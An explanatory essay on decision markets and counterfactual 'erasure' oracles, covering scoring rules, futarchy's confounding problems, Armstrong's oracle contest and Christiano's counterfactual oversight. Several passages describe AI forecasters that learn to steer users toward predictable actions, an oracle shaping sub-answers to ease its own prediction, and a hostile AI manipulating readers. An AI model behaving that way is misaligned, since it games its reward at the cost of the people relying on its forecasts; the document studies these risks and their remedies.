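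*Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic*, a separate simulation, estimates that each patient infected more than 2.3 others until mid-October, so the rapid spread that the CDC had assumed did continue for some weeks. By December the number had dropped well below one in Liberia but was still about 1.9 in Sierra Leone. The simulation represents public health measures and people's own precautions together, as a fall of about 19 per cent in the density of contacts. It therefore cannot show how many cases were prevented by the international response and how many by Liberians' own precautions.

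## Markets that forecast the result of each option

*Report 9* projected deaths under several sets of measures as well as under none, so ministers could use it to compare policies. Action-conditional forecasts like these are the main alternative to a forecast of the erasure world, because the decision-maker can choose the action with the best predicted result. But she will take only one action, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others, and a forecaster may gain by deliberately getting those wrong.

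### What the action has to account for

In Boeken and colleagues' pandemic example, it was correct to forecast many infections without distancing and few with it, but no single forecast of infections was correct. If the officials order distancing, anyone can check the forecast for distancing by counting infections. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast *observationally correct* if it is right about the actions people may take after hearing it, and *counterfactually correct* if it is right about the other actions.

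The pair stays correct only if the forecast affects infections through the officials' order alone, not, for instance, by frightening people into staying at home. Vague options can also break this condition. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, imagines a professor who asks how much he would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without saying what he would order. A forecast that he won't enjoy a restaurant may lead him to choose a cheap dish there, which makes the forecast come true. More detailed options would prevent this but make the list longer. Hudson shows that the professor can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, so 1,000 options take about ten comparisons.

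The action and the outcome must also have no hidden cause in common. Suppose distancing normally limits infections to 10,000, but to 30,000 if a new variant has arrived. The officials have private test results that show whether it has, while the forecaster knows only that the chance is even. After a gloomy forecast, the officials order distancing whatever the tests show, and infections with distancing average 20,000. After a mild forecast, they order it only if the tests show the variant, and infections with distancing average 30,000. The correct figure for distancing therefore depends on the forecast again. If the officials published the test results, the forecaster could give separate figures for distancing with and without the variant.

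### A market for each option

The economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1996 that decision-makers get forecasts of each option's result from traders, as he recounts in *My Best Idea* (2026). He calls a market used this way a *decision market*, and government by such markets *futarchy*. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a decision market as having two parts, a separate market for each action and a rule that turns the prices into a decision.

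Suppose a company can launch either a kettle or a toaster. The simplest decision market works like this:

1. Traders buy and sell kettle tickets, which pay £1 if the kettle succeeds, and toaster tickets, which pay £1 if the toaster succeeds.
2. When trading closes, the company launches the product whose tickets cost more.
3. Tickets for that product pay out according to its success. The company cancels all trades in the other tickets and returns the money.

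Because of the cancellations, a trader who buys a kettle ticket loses nothing if the company launches the toaster, so she only has to consider how likely the kettle is to succeed if launched. If she thinks the chance is 50 per cent, she will pay up to 50p for the ticket.

### Why a forecaster may prefer the worse product

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (Othman and Sandholm, 2010) starts with a single expert. Suppose she knows that the kettle has a 50 per cent chance of success and the toaster 25 per cent. The company launches whichever product she rates higher, and pays her £100 minus £100 times her squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

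| | Honest forecasts | Misleading forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 50% | 20% |
| Toaster | 25% | 25% |
| Product launched | Kettle | Toaster |
| Her average payment | £75.00 | £81.25 |
| Chance of success | 50% | 25% |

Suppose a company asks an expert to forecast whether a toaster and a kettle would succeed, then launches the product with the higher forecast. The toaster will probably fail, which makes its result easier to predict than the kettle's. If the expert gives the kettle a falsely low forecast, the company launches the toaster and pays her for the easier forecast. Nobody discovers the false forecast because the company never launches the kettle. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, gives her the right incentives if the company always picks the product with the higher forecast.

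They found a related problem in markets, where a trader can gain by exaggerating. Suppose the toaster's true chance is 40 per cent but its tickets cost 10p, while kettle tickets cost the correct 50p. An automated dealer pays each trader for the amount by which her trade reduces the squared error, again on a scale of £100. If the last trader moves the toaster price to the correct 40p, the company launches the kettle, cancels her trades and pays her nothing. If she moves it to 51p, the company launches the toaster, which is the worse product. She then earns £7.79 on average, because her price is 11p too high but the old one was 30p too low.

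The company can align the expert's interests with its own by paying her for results. If she receives £100 when the launched product succeeds, in the first example she earns £50 on average by forecasting honestly and £25 by misleading the company. But she would also earn £50 by forecasting 99 per cent for the kettle and 1 per cent for the toaster. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for accuracy, which must be worth less than the difference between the best option and the next best. With a bonus of up to £20, she earns £65 by forecasting honestly and £41.25 by steering the company to the toaster.

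The company then gets an exact forecast for the kettle but learns only that the toaster's chance is lower. It also needs to know roughly how far apart the options are. Hudson objects to paying for results because the decision-maker has to write down exactly what she values. That is easy for a company that wants a successful product, but much harder for a government that has to weigh deaths against closed schools.

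If the company launches many similar products, it can instead estimate how much of the expert's error was unavoidable and not penalize her for it. An honest expert would then receive no penalty for either product, so she would have no reason to prefer either the toaster or the kettle. She could therefore still mislead the company without losing anything.

### Launching the worse product now and then

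The remedy in Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, is to give every option some chance of being chosen, and to divide the score by that chance. Suppose the company launches the product with the higher forecast nine times out of ten and the other one time in ten. If the expert rates the kettle higher, her average penalty is

0.9 × (kettle error ÷ 0.9) + 0.1 × (toaster error ÷ 0.1) = kettle error + toaster error.

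The probabilities cancel, even if she rates the toaster higher and they swap, so she gains nothing by influencing the decision. Her average squared error is 0.25 if she forecasts honestly for the kettle and 0.34 if she says 20 per cent, so the lie that used to earn her £6.25 now costs her £9.

Like random erasure, this remedy turns ordinary decisions into a randomised trial. Erasure occasionally hides the forecast at random, whereas the rule of Chen and colleagues occasionally overrides the decision at random and scores the expert's prediction of what happens under the option drawn. Dividing the score by one tenth makes each toaster launch count as ten, just as each untreated severe patient in the hospital's records counted as five. Erasure needs no division because it scores only one kind of case, so dividing by the probability of erasure would multiply every reward by the same number.

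When erasure hides a forecast, the decision-maker can still do whatever seems sensible without it, but when chance overrides the decision, the company has to launch a product that it expects to do worse. In the example, this reduces its average chance of success from 50 to 47.5 per cent. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) identifies this inefficiency as a drawback of the method.

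The company could launch the weaker product less often, but those launches would then each count for more and be too rare for forecasters to learn much from them. If the company launched it one time in a thousand, each launch would count as a thousand. Hudson adds that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad option, however small the probability. For example, few people would believe a government that promised to leave one epidemic in a hundred unchecked, and forecasters who didn't believe it would have no reason to be honest about that option.

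### Paying two forecasters to beat each other

Hudson's own solution, which needs no random launches, is for the company to hire two forecasters and pay each one her own accuracy score minus the other's. If one of them steers the company towards the toaster, which is easier to forecast, both scores rise equally and her pay doesn't change. The company takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each product, then launches the product whose forecast is best.

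Suppose both forecasters rate the kettle at 20 per cent and the toaster at 25. The company launches the toaster and each forecaster earns nothing. If either had raised her kettle forecast to the true 50 per cent, the company would have launched the kettle, and she would have won £9 on average from her rival, who was still forecasting 20.

Exaggeration fails too. If both forecasters rate the kettle correctly but put the toaster at 60 per cent, one of them can correct her toaster forecast to 25 per cent. The company still launches the toaster, because it uses the more favourable forecast, and she wins £12.25 on average.

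Hudson proves that whenever neither forecaster can gain by changing only her own forecasts, the company chooses the best option and both forecasts for that option are honest. Hudson also proves that a symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this only if it is zero-sum, meaning that one forecaster's gain is the other's loss.

The company still can't rely on the forecasts for products it doesn't launch. Both forecasters could rate the toaster at 5 per cent and lose nothing. To get honest forecasts for several options, the company has to choose among them at random, but it can limit the draw to options it would be willing to take.

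The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, which real forecasters rarely do. Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast the results of eight actions for a simulated user. Networks trained only for their own accuracy learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. These networks became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the user's results soon stopped improving. Networks trained to beat a rival became more accurate about all the actions, and the user's results kept improving. In a second test, competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same network removed manipulation that the network had already learned. The tests used no real-world data, so they provide only early support for the method.

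### When the price reflects the reason for the decision

Even honest forecasters can mislead a decision-maker who misreads their answers. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight (2025) imagines that the chair of Tesla's board uses a decision market to decide whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders think that a new chief executive would be slightly better for the share price. But they have heard a rumour that the chair hates Musk and might damage the company to hurt him. They would take a firing as a sign that the rumour is probably true, so they expect a low share price if she fires him. The forecasts therefore favour keeping him, although firing him would help the share price.

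In the notation Hoyer and Pearl used, the market estimates P(price | fired), but the chair needs P(price | do(fire)). Her hatred is a hidden cause of both the decision and the outcome, and the condition of Boeken and colleagues rules out such causes. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* made this point in 2015, before Dynomight's post, and Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, already listed "decision selection bias" among the potential problems.

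Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which the board knows more than the traders do. A simple version has two equally likely states of the company's market:

| Demand for the company's products | Share price if the chief executive goes | Share price if he stays |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | £100 | £90 |
| Strong | £110 | £115 |
| Average | £105 | £102.50 |

The traders don't know whether demand is weak or strong. On their information, firing him is better by £2.50 a share. But they know the board can see demand and will fire him only if it is weak, so they price the shares at £100 if he goes and £115 if he stays. A shareholder who compares the two prices will wrongly conclude that he should stay.

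Hanson designed his example as a worst case. He argues that such reversals are rare, using a range of similar diagrams that vary the relation between the two share prices. The diagrams contain no data about real boards, so they cannot show how often reversals occur in practice.

If the board reveals what it knows, or lets people who know it trade, the prices become £100 and £90 when demand is weak, or £110 and £115 when it is strong. In both cases, the higher price marks the better option. Hanson also suggests that the board roll two dice and, if both show one, toss a coin to decide. If trades count only when the coin decides, the prices are the correct averages of £105 and £102.50.

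But then the company cancels the trades 35 times out of 36, so a trader who expects a 20 per cent profit if her trade counts will make less than 0.6 per cent on average. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, from the newsletter of the forecasting site Manifold, asks why anyone would correct a conditional price when a savings account pays 4 per cent.

Hanson suggests a less disruptive kind of randomisation: rejecting 5 per cent of the changes that would otherwise go ahead. One reader asked whether trades would have to count only when chance made the decision, and the example suggests they would. If the board randomly keeps the chief executive in 5 per cent of the cases where it would have fired him, the ordinary price for keeping him falls only from £115 to about £114. If trades in that market count only after a random rejection, the price is £90. This is below the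 £100 price for firing him, which correctly shows that firing helps in the cases where the board would do it.

### Coins that trade for more than they are worth

If the board promised to follow the prices, its private motives and knowledge would no longer matter. Dynomight argues that this promise would still not be enough, because traders may learn something before the market closes. In its example, coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59 per cent chance of being one that always lands heads; otherwise it always lands tails. At the close, the organisers flip the coin whose tickets cost more, pay £1 a ticket if it lands heads, and cancel the trades on the other coin.

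Coin B lands either always heads or always tails, and coin A is the better choice until somebody finds out which. But a trader who expects this to come out before the market closes will pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise, the organisers will flip it and she will win. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the organisers won't flip it and she will get her money back.

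Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, set up this market and arranged to reveal the truth about coin B a day before the close. The price of B soon rose to about 90 per cent. Everybody knew the truth by the close, so choosing by the final prices could still give the right coin. Only someone who had acted on the earlier prices would have chosen badly.

Dynomight accepted this, and described a version in which the error can last until the close. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once, and an equal chance that the organisers reveal the truth about B. Hanson (2025), in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that B would trade well above 59p in this version too. To see why, imagine 200 such markets:

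- In 100 of them, the market closes first. The organisers flip B, which lands heads 59 times.
- In the other 100, the truth comes out first. The organisers flip B in the 59 cases where it always lands heads, and cancel the trades on it in the other 41.

Altogether they flip B 159 times and get 118 heads, so a ticket is worth about 74p. The organisers therefore choose B whenever the market closes early, although A is more likely to land heads. This mistake lowers their chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but they would make the same choice if A landed heads 70 per cent of the time, and it would then lower their chance by 11 points.

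Hanson replies that the bias arises only when information arrives after traders set a price but before the decision. He recommends announcing that the decision is coming shortly before making it, and using the prices from that moment. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would run a new market at each possible time, with a choice between coin A, coin B and waiting. A ticket on B would then count only if the organisers flipped B immediately, and would be worth 59p.

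This answers the coin examples, but a real board would have to make sure that no important news arrived between reading the price and making the decision. The Manifold newsletter describes the coin market as an artificial edge case, partly because its organisers revealed the truth on a schedule. Companies also publish their results on a schedule, so traders could often expect news before a decision.

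Dynomight proved more generally that if a market cancels trades when the price is below a cutoff, no payout formula can make traders always bid what they believe about an option. Payouts depend only on cases where the option goes ahead, so two traders who agree about those cases but disagree about the cancelled ones will bid the same, even if one of them expects a much worse result from the option overall. Random decisions avoid this problem because they change which cases go ahead. Dynomight accepts that such fixes exist but says they all have drawbacks, and recommends treating ordinary conditional prices as sceptically as any other observational statistics.

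The newsletter also reports a rock-paper-scissors match in which Manifold traders used a decision market to choose their moves and won 4–3. Random moves would win such a match half the time, so the win is very weak evidence for decision markets.

### When the erasure forecast is redundant

If the finance director already has a reliable action-conditional schedule for the strong company, the erasure forecast of £110 only repeats one of its two prices, the one if she spends £20 million. In general, an erasure forecast cannot improve her choice if the schedule covers every action she could take, draws on at least the same information, and describes what each action would cause. With the schedule, she also doesn't need to work out what she would have done without a forecast.

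Such a schedule is much harder to get when many people react to the forecast. The 26 companies' profits depended on investors and customers whom nobody controlled. Even with just ten large investors, each deciding whether to buy, a complete schedule would have needed 1,024 entries, one for each combination of decisions. An investor choosing among the companies could ask only about her own purchase, but the answer would still depend on what the others had read. With erasure, the oracle needs only one forecast for each company, and the forecasters don't have to list anyone's possible reactions.

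A schedule may also be unavailable because nobody will ever try some of the options, or because the decision-maker can neither reveal her reasons nor choose at random. She can still occasionally hide a forecast and let people act as they normally would. But if they always do the same thing, the forecast may not help her judge the alternatives. For example, a hospital that sends every pneumonia patient with asthma to intensive care would learn nothing from the forecast about their risk at home.

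## Asking what people would have produced without the answer

A reader who gets a number from the erasure world, such as a share price, has to work out what it implies about the actual world. This matters much less when the oracle's answer is a text that is useful for its content. Suppose a software company asks what program its engineers would write if nobody read the oracle's answer and they spent six months looking for a faster way to sort the company's data. The company reads the answer, so the engineers never start, and the forecast of what they will write is false. But if the program sorts the data faster, it does so in either world, and the company can test it in an afternoon.

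An answer like the program gives the company a new option, whereas a share price helps the finance director choose between the options she already has.

### A contest for good questions

In *Contest*, Armstrong (2019) offered $1,000 in prizes for questions that would get useful work out of an oracle without adding to the risk. He warned that a counterfactual oracle's answer might mean nothing to its users, because it describes a world they do not live in. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (June 2020), he gave the $350 prize for the best counterfactual question to Wei Dai, who had described the erasure design as a form of ordinary machine learning. He said the best suggestions used the oracle to speed up difficult human work, by asking what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves.

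Dai's first entry in the *Contest* proposed asking for the best posts of some future period on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. If the answer is erased, the researchers carry on as usual. When the period ends, a program measures how similar the predicted posts are to the ones that readers rated most highly. Dai later extended the idea to newspapers, journals and other publications under the title "Plagiarize the future". Users could read the predicted articles to advance their research, prepare for disasters or make money.

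These cases require no extra work, because people write the posts and articles anyway. Users get a result today that the forum might have taken a year to reach, and they can spend that year building on it. But the result is no better than what people would have written. Someone in the same discussion proposed asking for an essay on the economic importance of coffee and scoring it by its similarity to an expert's essay, then added that this gives only human levels of performance.

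A text can also be valuable because of who produced it. One contestant suggested asking how a citizens' assembly would vote, such as the one in which 99 randomly chosen people considered Ireland's abortion law. A minister could learn from a good prediction what ordinary people conclude after hearing the evidence, but the prediction would not have the authority of a real vote. The contestant thought such questions were more suitable for testing an oracle than for making laws.

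### Somebody has to do the work

The oracle can predict the engineers' program only if they would actually write one when its answer is erased. If they would do nothing, the correct prediction is a blank page. Armstrong and O'Rourke's question about a medical treatment needs a real test for the same reason. Without one, the recorded result will be "not tested" whether or not the treatment works, and an accurate oracle will predict that.

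If a hospital promises to run a 500-patient trial of a drug whenever erasure occurs, the oracle can predict the trial's report, including its figures, even though no patient has taken the drug. The predicted report is only as reliable as the oracle's earlier predictions of trials. A program or a mathematical proof is different because the reader can check it directly. Several contestants proposed asking for proofs, which a computer can check when erasure occurs, so nobody has to do the research.

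If the engineers' project costs $1 million and the chance of erasure is 1 per cent, the company pays $10,000 per question on average. If the program would save it $50,000, the company would never commission the project without the oracle, but it gains $40,000 on average by asking.

Making erasure rarer reduces the cost of each question but not the cost of training the oracle:

| Chance of erasure | Average cost per question | Questions needed for 100 completed projects | Cost of 100 completed projects |
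|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 million |
| 1% | $10,000 | 10,000 | $100 million |
| 0.001% | $10 | 10 million | $100 million |

Training an oracle that needed 100 such examples would therefore cost $100 million, whatever the rate of erasure. It would cost less if the oracle could learn most of what it needs from programs people have already written.

Questions that compare many options give the oracle even less to learn from. Armstrong imagines choosing which of a million projects on AI safety to fund. The users ask the oracle which team would most consistently do better than the others. If erasure occurs, they pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare the results. If the oracle were scored only when its chosen team was one of the two, it would be scored twice in a million erasures, or once in 50 million questions at an erasure rate of 1 per cent. It would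 have to judge nearly every team from what it had learned about others.

### Insurance against erasure

When the oracle's answer is erased, the software company would have to spend $1 million on a program worth $50,000, so it will be tempted to cancel the project. If the oracle predicts that cancellation, its answer will be a blank page every time. Hudson had a similar doubt about promises to take a bad option at random.

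Participants in the contest discussed "erasure insurance", which pays out when erasure occurs. One suggested using the money to compensate clients who had to do without an oracle for a while. Another wanted it to give people in the erasure world more resources than they could otherwise afford. The same kind of policy could pay for the engineers. At a 1 per cent chance of erasure, the premium for $1 million of cover would be $10,000 plus the insurer's margin, so a small firm could ask for the results of a project it could not afford. The insurer should pay the engineers directly, because a firm that received the money would still be tempted to cancel the project and keep the money.

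The insurer's risk depends on whether the random draws are separate or shared. If 100 firms each ask one question and have separate draws, the insurer expects one claim, and about 98 per cent of the time it will face three or fewer. A single draw that hid every oracle's answer at once would stop oracles from learning to predict one another's influence, but it would leave the insurer with either no claims or a bill for $100 million.

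### One consultation in 100,000

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had earlier proposed a similar arrangement for machines that make many decisions, such as buying and selling assets. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, the machine predicts what a person would say if consulted about each decision and acts on that prediction. With a very small probability, for example 0.001 per cent, it also consults the person. The reply can come much later and helps to improve the predictions.

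A machine that makes a million decisions a day would consult a person about ten of them. If each consultation takes an hour and costs $100, supervision costs a tenth of a cent per decision. The machine does not wait for the reply, so the person can spend hours on a question that the machine settles in seconds. The predicted advice may therefore be better than what the person would have said in a hurry.

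What an adviser would have said about buying an asset is as relevant as if she had said it, because whether the asset is a good purchase does not usually depend on whether a machine asked her.

Christiano gives two reasons for keeping some real consultations. A person who answered only one question a century might forget what the job was, and the machine needs examples to learn from. But he expects a sophisticated machine to need very few examples. Anyone who has heard someone say "Please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them.

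The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023) describes a project by Christiano to study the idea. The project was recommended for a $50,000 grant, and one of its aims was to help people supervise machines in fields too complex for them to reason about unaided. Without such help, a perfect prediction of their advice would repeat their mistakes.

### What random selection guarantees

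Christiano later called the method *counterfactual oversight*. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, he explains why training cases should be selected at random, after the system has produced its answer. If the system cannot predict which cases will be selected, there can be no noticeable difference between those and the rest, so a system that does well on the selected cases must also do well on the others. He thinks developers usually don't need such strict randomness, but that it is worth knowing a robust method exists for extreme cases.

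Dai applies the same reasoning to oracles in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. Erasure turns the current question into a training case, and a computer compares the oracle's prediction with the engineers' program. The engineers may read the question but must not see the prediction, because they might copy parts of it.

The guarantee is only that the oracle will do as well on the answers people read as on the erased ones, so it could still do badly on both. Dai warns that an oracle built with current methods might do very badly while it adjusts to new conditions. If each project takes six months, the oracle's developers will also learn of its mistakes six months late.

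Checking erased answers also doesn't rule out rare errors. Suppose the developers check 1,000 erased answers and find no serious mistakes. The true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If 1 per cent of answers are erased, people would have read 99,000 other answers in the same period, and up to about 300 of those could contain a serious mistake.

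The guarantee also covers only accuracy about the world in which the answer is erased. This seriously limits its use for share prices but hardly matters for the engineers' program.

A text is also harder to score than a price. Squared error rewards an oracle for giving the average outcome, which is sensible for a price but not for a program. If the engineers were equally likely to write either of two programs, an oracle rewarded for similarity might do best by giving a mixture that resembled both but did not run.

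Armstrong and O'Rourke have a scoring rule that avoids this when there are only a few possible answers. The oracle names one answer and a probability *o* that it is correct. In the simplest version, it earns 2*o* − *o*² if the answer is correct and −*o*² if it is not. If the true probability is *q*, its average reward is

2*oq* − *o*²,

which is highest when *o* = *q*, where it equals *q*². The oracle therefore does best by naming the likeliest answer and giving its honest probability. For example, if there is a 60 per cent chance that the engineers would choose the first of two designs, naming that design earns 0.36 on average and naming the other earns 0.16. The rule is no use for a whole program, because the chance of predicting every character correctly is close to zero. The company could use it to find out which design the engineers would choose, and then ask for a program of that design.

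### Texts that go out of date when people read them

A proof from the erasure world is just as good in the actual world, but many texts refer to events that may now happen differently. For example, the best forum posts often respond to other posts. Once researchers have read the predicted posts, they will write about something else, so a predicted reply to an article that nobody will now write may make little sense.

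Plans are especially vulnerable because acting on them can make their assumptions false. Suppose a company asks what marketing plan its staff would produce in six months, and the plan assumes that a rival charges £20. The company puts the plan into effect immediately, and the rival responds by cutting its price to £15, so the plan no longer works. A careful reader can look for such assumptions only if they are written in the plan.

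The contest entry "Debate prep" deals with the problem by asking repeatedly. An oracle predicts the transcript of a coming debate, and a candidate uses it to prepare. The oracle then predicts the debate again with the candidate better prepared, and they repeat this until she consistently wins or erasure occurs. The first transcript is out of date as soon as she prepares better answers, but she can use it to find her weak points. The last transcript describes a debate that she wins without having read it, so she should then leave her preparation as it is. If she tries a new reply, her opponent may say something that appears in none of the transcripts.

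### When an AI system would have done the writing

The people in the erasure world may have help from other AI systems. One participant in the contest asked what would happen if an AI had written some of the forum's best posts. Someone replied by suggesting a question about a private forum used only by a team of safety researchers. Whether AI authorship makes the answer less useful depends on what the user wants. A working program is useful whoever would have written it, but an AI's answer doesn't tell the user what human experts would conclude. Contestants also feared that a hostile AI could use such texts to manipulate their readers, and erasure alone does not prevent this.

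Some AI help may be deliberate. In Evan Hubinger's entry, which won $50, a person who answers an erased question could put parts of it to the oracle. Suppose the person spends a day on the question and asks ten smaller ones, each of which also has a 1 per cent chance of erasure and may lead to ten more. People would still do only about a hundredth of a day's work on average per original question, but the answer could draw on far more than one person's effort. One participant worried that the oracle might answer the smaller questions in a way that made the main answer easier to predict. Hubinger considered rewarding the oracle only if all the smaller answers were erased too, but people would then have to do everything themselves. With four levels of questions and ten smaller questions at each step, that would take 1,111 days of work.

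### From erasure to language models

In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and others proposed using a large language model, a system trained to predict text, to predict the research people would write under favourable conditions. This doesn't require spending $1 million on a project, because the model has already learned from existing documents. But nobody can check the prediction unless somebody does the research.

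The results also depend on how the user describes the document. When Hubinger and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution existed. When they added that the document was a technical report from ARC, a research organisation, it wrote an introduction claiming to present a full solution. This is no evidence that the model had found one. These were single samples from a long-outdated model, so they illustrate the difficulty but don't show how common it is today.

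Asking a model for text from the future may not work either. GPT-3.5 often judged news articles inauthentic if they carried a date after 2022, even when it had accepted the same articles with earlier dates. If asked for next year's research, such a model may produce what somebody today would write if they were pretending to be in the future.

Hubinger and colleagues were more concerned that ambitious requests would make the model predict an AI author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess probably came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. To see how strong this effect can be, suppose the model thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a very capable AI is already writing research. Suppose also that a full solution has a 50 per cent chance of appearing this year if such an AI exists, and a 0.1 per cent chance if only people are working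 on it. Given that the solution appears, the probability that the AI exists is

(0.01 × 0.5) ÷ (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001),

or about 83 per cent. A modest progress report that was equally likely in both cases would leave the probability at 1 per cent. One of their suggestions is therefore to ask for less. Users could try a series of increasingly ambitious requests and stop when the answers no longer improve.

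The erasure design avoids this problem because it does not assume that the work succeeds. The user asks what the engineers will write if a random draw hides the answer. The draw is not evidence of how good they are or who is helping them. If they would probably fail, the oracle predicts a failed project. That is disappointing, but it gives the company a reason not to spend $1 million on it.

More recent proposals rely less on predicting what would happen without the answer. The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues described in 2026 estimates what will happen if people read what the system releases. A company with a predicted program could ask such a system how likely the program is to work once installed, and later check whether the estimate was right.
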